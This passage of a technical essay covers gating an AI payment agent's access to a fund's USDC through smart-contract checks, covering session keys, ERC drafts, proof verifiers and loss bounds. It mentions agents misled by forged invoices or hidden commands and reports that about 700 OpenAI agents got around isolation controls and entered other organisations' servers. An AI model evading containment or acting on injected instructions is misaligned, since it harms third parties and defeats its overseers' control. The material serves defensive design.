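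Validators can run all four tests on an open model if the operator supplies the complete transcript. With closed models, they are mostly limited to the first. Anthropic requires developers to send Claude's reasoning back unmodified when Claude uses tools, and if the reasoning display is off, the system ignores any text they insert. A tester could edit the visible conversation but not the hidden reasoning.

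The provider could run the altered cases itself and attach an inference proof to each. The validators would choose the alterations and could check, without seeing the model's weights, that the committed model produced every result. They would still need to see at least the part of the trace they want to change. Price is no longer the main obstacle. If an invoice contains 30 details that might matter, removing each one separately and running each version 20 times takes 600 runs. At the 6.4 cents Solberg reports for a proof of 4,096 tokens, this costs about $38.

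Even if the agent pays in all 20 runs without a particular detail, removing that detail could still stop payment in up to 14% of runs, by the same reasoning as for the auditing firm's clean test. Testing details one at a time also misses combinations. Suppose a false urgency note and a forged approval are each enough to make the agent pay. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Thirty details form 435 pairs, and testing those as well would cost another $557. Testing larger combinations soon becomes impractical, and no number of runs can reveal a cause that isn't on the list, such as a habit the model learned in training.

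Researchers can search a model's hidden activations for causes that nobody thought to remove. *Why2Speak* uses small programs called probes to estimate the model's decision from these activations at different points in the trace. If a probe can predict "pay" before the agent has written the comparison, the comparison probably came after the decision. *Why2Speak* also compares the reason a probe detects with the reason the model gives.

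But a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Because most invoices are genuine, the activations may indicate early on that the agent is likely to pay, even though the comparison could still change the outcome. To find out what drives the payment, a tester has to alter the trace or the activations and see whether the payment changes. For a closed model, the provider would have to run the probe. An inference proof could show that the probe ran on the right model, but the fund would still need evidence that the probe measures what its developers claim.

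## Smart contracts that permit or refuse the action

The contract that holds the fund's money can limit the damage from an agent's bad decision by checking each payment request against rules that the agent can't change. This check doesn't require the agent's reason for requesting 8,000 USDC, which no available test can establish for certain.

### The gate in pseudocode

With a challenge window, the gate needs two functions. The agent calls `request`, and once the window has closed, anyone can call `execute`:

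```
request(payee, amount, number, credential, proof, signature):
    action = hash(ledger, this contract, agent, payee, amount, number)
    require  signature on action matches the agent's registered key
    require  number is unused
    require  proof shows that the agent's program produced action
    mark number as used
    store action with payee, amount, credential and time

execute(action):
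    require  action is stored, unpaid and not successfully challenged
    require  the challenge window is over
    require  the agent's permission is still active
    require  credential has an accepted issuer and is unexpired
    require  payee is on the list of approved suppliers
    require  amount + total paid today ≤ 10,000 USDC
    mark action as paid and add amount to today's total
    transfer amount to payee
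```

If any `require` line fails, the ledger cancels the whole call and no money moves. Each check prevents a different failure:

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Signature | A stranger sends requests in the agent's name |
| Credential and expiry | The agent keeps paying after its authorisation has lapsed |
| Proof for this action | The operator attaches a valid proof for one payment to a different one |
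| One-time number | Someone submits the same valid request again |
| Payee | The agent sends money to a thief's address |
| Daily limit | Many small payments empty the fund |
| Challenge window | The money is gone before anyone can show that the result was false |

A hundred payments at the fund's original limit of 10,000 USDC per payment would empty the fund, possibly within minutes. The pseudocode therefore limits the total paid per calendar day.

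Submitting a valid request a second time is called a replay. Requests are public, so a supplier who has received 8,000 USDC could copy the request from the ledger and send it again with the agent's genuine signature. The copy fails because the contract has marked the request's number as used. The hash also covers the ledger and the contract's address, because the fund might run the same contract on both Ethereum and Base, and a number used on one would still be unused on the other.

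The contract computes `action` itself from the payee and amount it will use, so a proof about any other payment fails. This works only if the proof also covers the program that turns the model's answer into a payment request, since that program could otherwise change the payee.

The last two lines mark the request as paid before sending the money. In the reverse order, a payee that is itself a contract could, with some tokens, call `execute` again during the transfer and receive the money twice.

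### Changes between check and payment

Suppose the agent submits a request on Monday and the challenge window ends on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the fund removes the supplier from the list for inflating its invoices. A contract that checked the list only on Monday would still pay. The pseudocode therefore checks the list, the credential and the agent's permission in `execute`, immediately before the transfer.

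A developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8301*, a proposed standard for agent workflows, describes a similar mistake. A contract can confirm that a mandate matches the hash on record, but the match doesn't show whether somebody has since frozen the mandate. The contract has to read the mandate's status at the time of use.

Amounts can also become outdated. If the fund owes 5,000 euros and the exchange rate rises from 1.10 to 1.12 USDC per euro during the window, the correct payment rises from 5,500 to 5,600 USDC. Another proposal, ERC-8211, lets a transaction read current values from the ledger when it executes. The Defiant's *Biconomy, Ethereum Foundation Unveil ERC-8211 Execution Standard for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that exchanges ETH for USDC and deposits the proceeds with a lending service. If the agent has to estimate the proceeds in advance, an overestimate makes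 the whole batch fail and an underestimate leaves some of the money idle.

Reading the rate at the last moment solves this problem but gives more power to anyone who can manipulate the rate at that moment. The fund should therefore cap the payment as well, for example at 5,700 USDC.

### Giving an agent a limited key

One private key controls everything in an ordinary Ethereum account, so an agent that holds this key can spend the whole balance. With account abstraction, contract code instead decides which transactions the account accepts. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, ordinary accounts have also been able to use such code while keeping their addresses, as Uniswap's *Delegation* explains.

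The fund can then give the agent a session key. Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026* defines this as a short-lived signing key that works only within set limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted contracts and an expiry time. Anyone who steals the key can do only what the agent could have done with it.

Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, a draft standard by McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), defines how an agent uses a permission that another account has granted:

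1. The fund's account creates a delegation, which names the agent and sets its limits.
2. To pay a supplier, the agent calls `redeemDelegations` on a contract called the delegation manager. It supplies the delegation and the payment it wants to make.
3. The manager checks the delegation and, if it is valid, instructs the fund's account to pay.

An agent can submit several payments together, and either all succeed or all fail. The standard leaves the form of the limits to each manager. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes one form, small contracts called caveat enforcers that restrict a delegation, for example to 100 USDC. The fund's account carries out the manager's instructions, so a flaw in the manager or in an enforcer can allow a payment that breaks the limit.

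Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft by Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), covers the earlier step in which an application asks for the permission. The wallet shows the request to the user, who can approve or reject it. The wallet can also grant a permission with different terms from those requested. In the standard's example, the wallet returns an allowance 65,536 times as large as the requested one, although the request ruled out adjustments. This is probably a mistake, but the fund should check the permission its wallet granted. *ERC-7715* also says that users ultimately have to trust their wallet software to enforce the limits.

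Both standards were still drafts in April 2026, but MetaMask's *Get supported permissions* already documents permissions based on ERC-7715, with expiry dates. Because a permission may lapse before the agent uses it, *ERC-7710* advises applications to simulate each call before sending it. It warns that the real call can still fail if the permission changes after the simulation. Such a failure doesn't harm the fund, because the payment doesn't go through.

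A valid permission doesn't show that the person who granted it had the authority to. An employee with access to the fund's wallet could give an agent 10,000 USDC a day without asking anyone. Newer drafts address parts of this problem. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026) starts from a verified principal, who gives an agent limited authority over regulated assets. Another draft, ERC-8436, has registries that record votes by groups of people and agents. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026), these registries don't carry out the decisions, so the fund's contract would still have to read the result and enforce it.

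### A common interface for proofs

The line in `request` that checks the proof could use *ERC-8274*, which proposes one function for all five kinds of evidence that the fund might accept:

verify(input hash, output hash, context, proof) → true or false

The fund's contract would pass `action` as the output hash. It could later switch from secure hardware to zero-knowledge proofs without changing its other rules. By contrast, *ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025) covers only zero-knowledge proofs.

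A zero-knowledge verifier and a contract that only checks one company's signature both return the same "true". Each verifier also reports a label for its method, but its developer chooses the label. The fund should therefore inspect a verifier contract's code and approve that particular contract, rather than accept every contract that reports the right label.

The proposal also lets a contract replace its verifier and emit a `VerifierUpdated` event. Anyone authorised to make this change can install a verifier that always returns "true". The event reveals the change only after it has taken effect.

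In version 0.2 of *ERC-8274*, one contract checks the proof without keeping records, and another checks the agent's registration and records the result. Around June 2026, this version was not yet in Ethereum's official repository. A developer in the proposal's discussion later reported leaving three more comments on it.

*ERC-8301* uses a workflow contract to enforce the order of several steps. The fund could require one agent to propose a payment and another to compare the invoice with the order before the payment can go ahead. The contract links each task and reply to the previous ones, so anyone can follow the chain from the first call to the final result. An earlier draft let developers choose whether each step had to wait for a valid proof of the previous step, as a payment should, or could run while that proof was pending.

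According to the proposal, trusting the result requires trusting only the workflow contract's rules, not the agents. This is true for the sequence of steps and for who submitted each reply, but not for the content of the replies. If both agents misread the same order, the contract records a complete chain that ends in a wrong payment. In late August 2026, a participant in the discussion noted that *ERC-8301* wasn't in the official repository either.

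The same participant warns that every layer can work correctly and still approve the wrong thing. An agent might show the policy checker a harmless payment and then carry out a different one, and the checker's verdict and its proof would both be valid. The participant's own project had this problem and fixed it by deriving the action that the verdict covers from the ledger's record of the transaction, instead of letting the agent specify it. The fund's gate likewise computes `action` itself.

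### A valid signature on "do not pay"

In *OnlyAgent*, the contract checks where an answer came from, and the agent's own code determines what the agent does with it. Suppose the fund protects its payment function with this gate and uses a real enclave instead of the mock signer.

The agent's program asks the model whether to pay an invoice. The model answers, "No, the order was for 800." The enclave signs the hash of this answer along with the other required data. The program calls the payment function anyway.

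The contract allows the payment because the caller is registered and the enclave's signature is genuine and less than two minutes old. It receives only a hash of the model's answer, so it can't detect that the answer was no. Only the agent's program could have stopped the payment, and the operator controls that program.

The gate accepts any signed answer from the model, even one unrelated to the action. It therefore can't enforce the rule that the project's documentation suggests for a digital artwork, which is that an agent may create it only after giving reasons ("No reasoning, no mint"). The gate also can't establish that an agent acted on its own, because a person can decide on an action, ask the model an unrelated question and attach the signed answer.

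The identity check is also weak, because it requires only that the caller own an ERC-8004 token, which anyone can get with a single transaction. The documentation says the two-minute limit prevents replay, but it mentions no one-time number. Unless the code includes a check that the documentation omits, an agent could use one signature ten times within two minutes and pay 80,000 USDC instead of 8,000.

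Two other parties have power over the gate. Anyone allowed to call `addTEEProvider` can add their own key to the list of trusted enclaves and sign answers that no model wrote. The demonstration agent doesn't hold its own private key; Bankr, the trading service in the Grok incident, signs and submits its transactions. Anyone who can make Bankr send a transaction from the agent's wallet therefore passes the identity check.

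The fund could repair the main flaw by moving the decision rule into the enclave. The enclave's program would require an answer in a fixed format, with a decision, a payee and an amount. It would sign the `action` hash only if the decision was "pay". The attestation would then cover the code that applies the rule, and the contract would check the exact payment the enclave approved.

### A test with simulated hospitals and traffic lights

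A gate can also run on a private ledger. *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) used Hyperledger Fabric, software for ledgers that only approved members can join. The network had three peers, which run the contracts, and one ordering service, which puts transactions in sequence.

Several agents process observations, plan an action and submit it to the ledger. A contract checks whether the agent is on a list and whether the action stays within set safety bounds. If both checks pass, the contract publishes an approval. An execution agent waits for this approval and then calls the outside service. The researchers tested the system on health alerts, stock orders and traffic signals, using simulated services.

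| | Without the ledger | With the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked | 0 | 14 |
| Average time per decision | 1.42 seconds | 1.82 seconds |
| Actions per second | About 55 | About 45 |

The averages come from 50 trials. Response time increased by 11–18% when the number of agents rose from 5 to 50, and requests began to queue above 50 agents. A delay of 0.4 seconds would hardly matter for paying invoices, though it might matter for a faster control system.

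The 14 blocked actions show the value of having rules but not of using a blockchain, because the system used for comparison let every action through. An ordinary program with the same list and safety bounds would presumably have blocked the same 14 actions with less delay. A ledger is useful when several organisations share control and none of them should be able to change the rules alone, but the experiment didn't test that situation.

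Jan and colleagues describe no tests with hostile agents, dishonest or faulty peers, or attempts to reach the services without going through the ledger. The last omission is the most serious, because the contract only publishes its approval. The ledger can't stop the execution agent, or anyone else with access to a service, from calling it without waiting for that approval.

### The most the fund can lose

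The fund's own gate controls the money directly, so the fund can calculate its maximum loss. Suppose the agent makes its first bad payment on Monday at 18:00, and the fund revokes its permission on Wednesday at 18:00. The agent can spend 10,000 USDC on each of three calendar days, for a total of

3 × 10,000 = 30,000 USDC,

or 3% of the fund's 1,000,000. More generally, if the daily limit is *L* and the fund needs *d* days to revoke the permission, the loss is at most

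*L*(*d* + 1).

The gate pays only approved suppliers, and no more than 10,000 USDC a day, however bad the agent's reasoning is. These limits hold even if the agent has read a forged invoice, followed a hidden command or run on the wrong model, or if someone has stolen its signing key. An outside thief would therefore need a supplier's help or access to a supplier's wallet to get the money.

The two days run from the first bad payment, not from its discovery, which is hard to meet because an invoice for 8,000 USDC instead of 800 may look normal for weeks. If the fund reviews its payments once a month and takes 30 days to react, it can lose 310,000 USDC. If it takes 99 days, it can lose everything. The gate limits how fast money can leave, but somebody still has to notice that something is wrong. The bound also applies to only one incident, because the losses can start again if the fund restores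 the agent's permission without fixing the cause.

The challenge window can reduce the loss further. If each payment waits two days and the fund spots the bad request during that time, it can revoke the permission and lose nothing, because `execute` checks the permission again.

A calendar-day limit also allows 10,000 USDC just before midnight and another 10,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit would prevent this, but the contract would have to store the time of each recent payment, which costs more gas. Either limit can also hold up legitimate payments. After one payment of 8,000 USDC, a second genuine invoice of the same size has to wait until the next day or be approved by a person.

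### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the money cannot leave the fund any other way. If the fund gives ten agents separate session keys, each with a daily limit of 10,000 USDC, together they can spend 100,000 USDC a day, so the contract needs one limit for the whole fund. The fund must also check for older permissions, such as one that allows a trading service to withdraw USDC. The agent must not be able to raise its own limit or add suppliers to the list.

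The contract's code must also be correct. USDC amounts have six decimal places, so the contract stores 10,000 USDC as 10,000,000,000 units. Many other tokens have 18 decimal places. A programmer who uses 18 by mistake sets the limit at 10¹⁶ USDC, so every payment would pass the check. A test with a payment of 10,001 USDC would reveal the error, but a test with an ordinary 8,000 USDC invoice would not.

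Many contracts let their owners replace the code so that they can fix such errors. Users call a fixed address, which forwards the call to the current version. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point that address to a new version, which could send the whole million to the key holder. But without an upgrade key, nobody can repair a serious bug. A reasonable compromise is to require several people to sign each upgrade and to delay it by a week, so that the fund can inspect the new code and withdraw its money if necessary. The fund also needs a way to revoke the agent's permission quickly, without that delay.

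Finally, the ledger has to accept the revocation in time. If congestion or deliberate blocking delays it by three days while the agent's payments still get through, the maximum loss rises from 30,000 to 60,000 USDC. The fund should prepare the revocation in advance and authorise more than one person to send it, in case one of them is unavailable.

The table lists whom the fund has to trust at each layer of the protocol. A failure in any layer before the gate can cost the fund money only up to the gate's limits, but those limits no longer hold if the gate fails.

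| Layer | Whom the fund trusts | If that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | The holder of the agent's key and the credential's issuer | An impostor or an unsuitable agent requests payments |
| Record of the reasoning | Whoever captures and stores the log | The unaltered record is false or incomplete |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developers of the proof system | A proof of a false result passes |
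| Re-running the model | At least one honest challenger with the necessary data | A false result becomes final |
| Secure hardware | Chip makers, firmware developers and anyone with physical access | A forged attestation passes |
| Inputs | Suppliers, data feeds and notaries | The right model works with false information |
| Judgement of the reasoning | Enough honest validators who don't share the same blind spot | Unsound reasoning passes |
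| Cause of the action | The testers and whoever gives them access to the model | The trace hides the real reason |
| Gate | The contract's programmers, the holders of its upgrade and owner keys, and the ledger's nodes | The agent or a key holder can take the whole fund |

### Actions that no contract controls

A contract can refuse an action only if the action has to pass through it. The fund's USDC can't move without the contract, but an agent with an email account can still order goods from a supplier for 500,000 USDC. The contract would block the payment, but the fund might still owe the money.

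A smart contract gate, such as a spending limit on a ledger, would not have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the investigation Brömme cites, about 700 OpenAI agents took part. They got around isolation controls and entered other organisations' servers, which run commands without checking a smart contract.

A gateway server can bring some ordinary services under a contract's control. For example, it can hold the password for the fund's email account, so the agent never sees it. To send an order, the agent submits a request to the contract, and the gateway sends the email only after the contract has approved it. *ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026) proposes a related registry in which a contract can determine who may use an agent tool, but the tool's server still has to check the contract and enforce the result.

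Users have to trust the gateway's operator, although the ledger was supposed to remove that kind of trust. The operator has the password and can send emails without approval, change an approved email or refuse to send it. The ledger shows what the contract approved, but the only record of what the gateway did is its own report. Anyone can check a payment on the ledger against its approval. The participant in the *ERC-8301* discussion who warned about mismatched approvals calls matching an action outside the ledger to its approval an unsolved problem.

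The fund could make abuse harder by running the gateway in a secure enclave or by requiring several independent operators to approve each use of the key. But most web services accept an ordinary password, and some machine has to hold the full password to log in. Kim (2026) notes in *ERC-8199* that session keys, shared keys and policy programs in secure enclaves all involve some degree of trust.

If a gateway acts unless it has received a revocation notice, it may miss the notice when its connection fails for a minute and send the email anyway. Developers discussing *ERC-8301* recommend that the gateway read the contract's current state instead. That request returns either an answer or an error, and the gateway can refuse to act on an error.

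Approvals can even disappear, because nodes sometimes replace the latest blocks with different ones (a reorganisation). As a developer in the *ERC-8274* discussion points out, the contract then loses its record that a one-time number was used. This does little harm for a payment on the same ledger, because the payment disappears too. But an email can't be unsent, and the agent could submit the same request again and have the gateway send a second order. The gateway should therefore wait until the ledger treats the block as final, which normally takes about 13 minutes on Ethereum, and keep its own list of completed requests.

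This gating helps only if the agent can't reach the service any other way, so the computer it runs on has to block every connection except the one to the gateway. OpenAI's isolation controls were also meant to restrict what its agents could reach, but the agents got around them.
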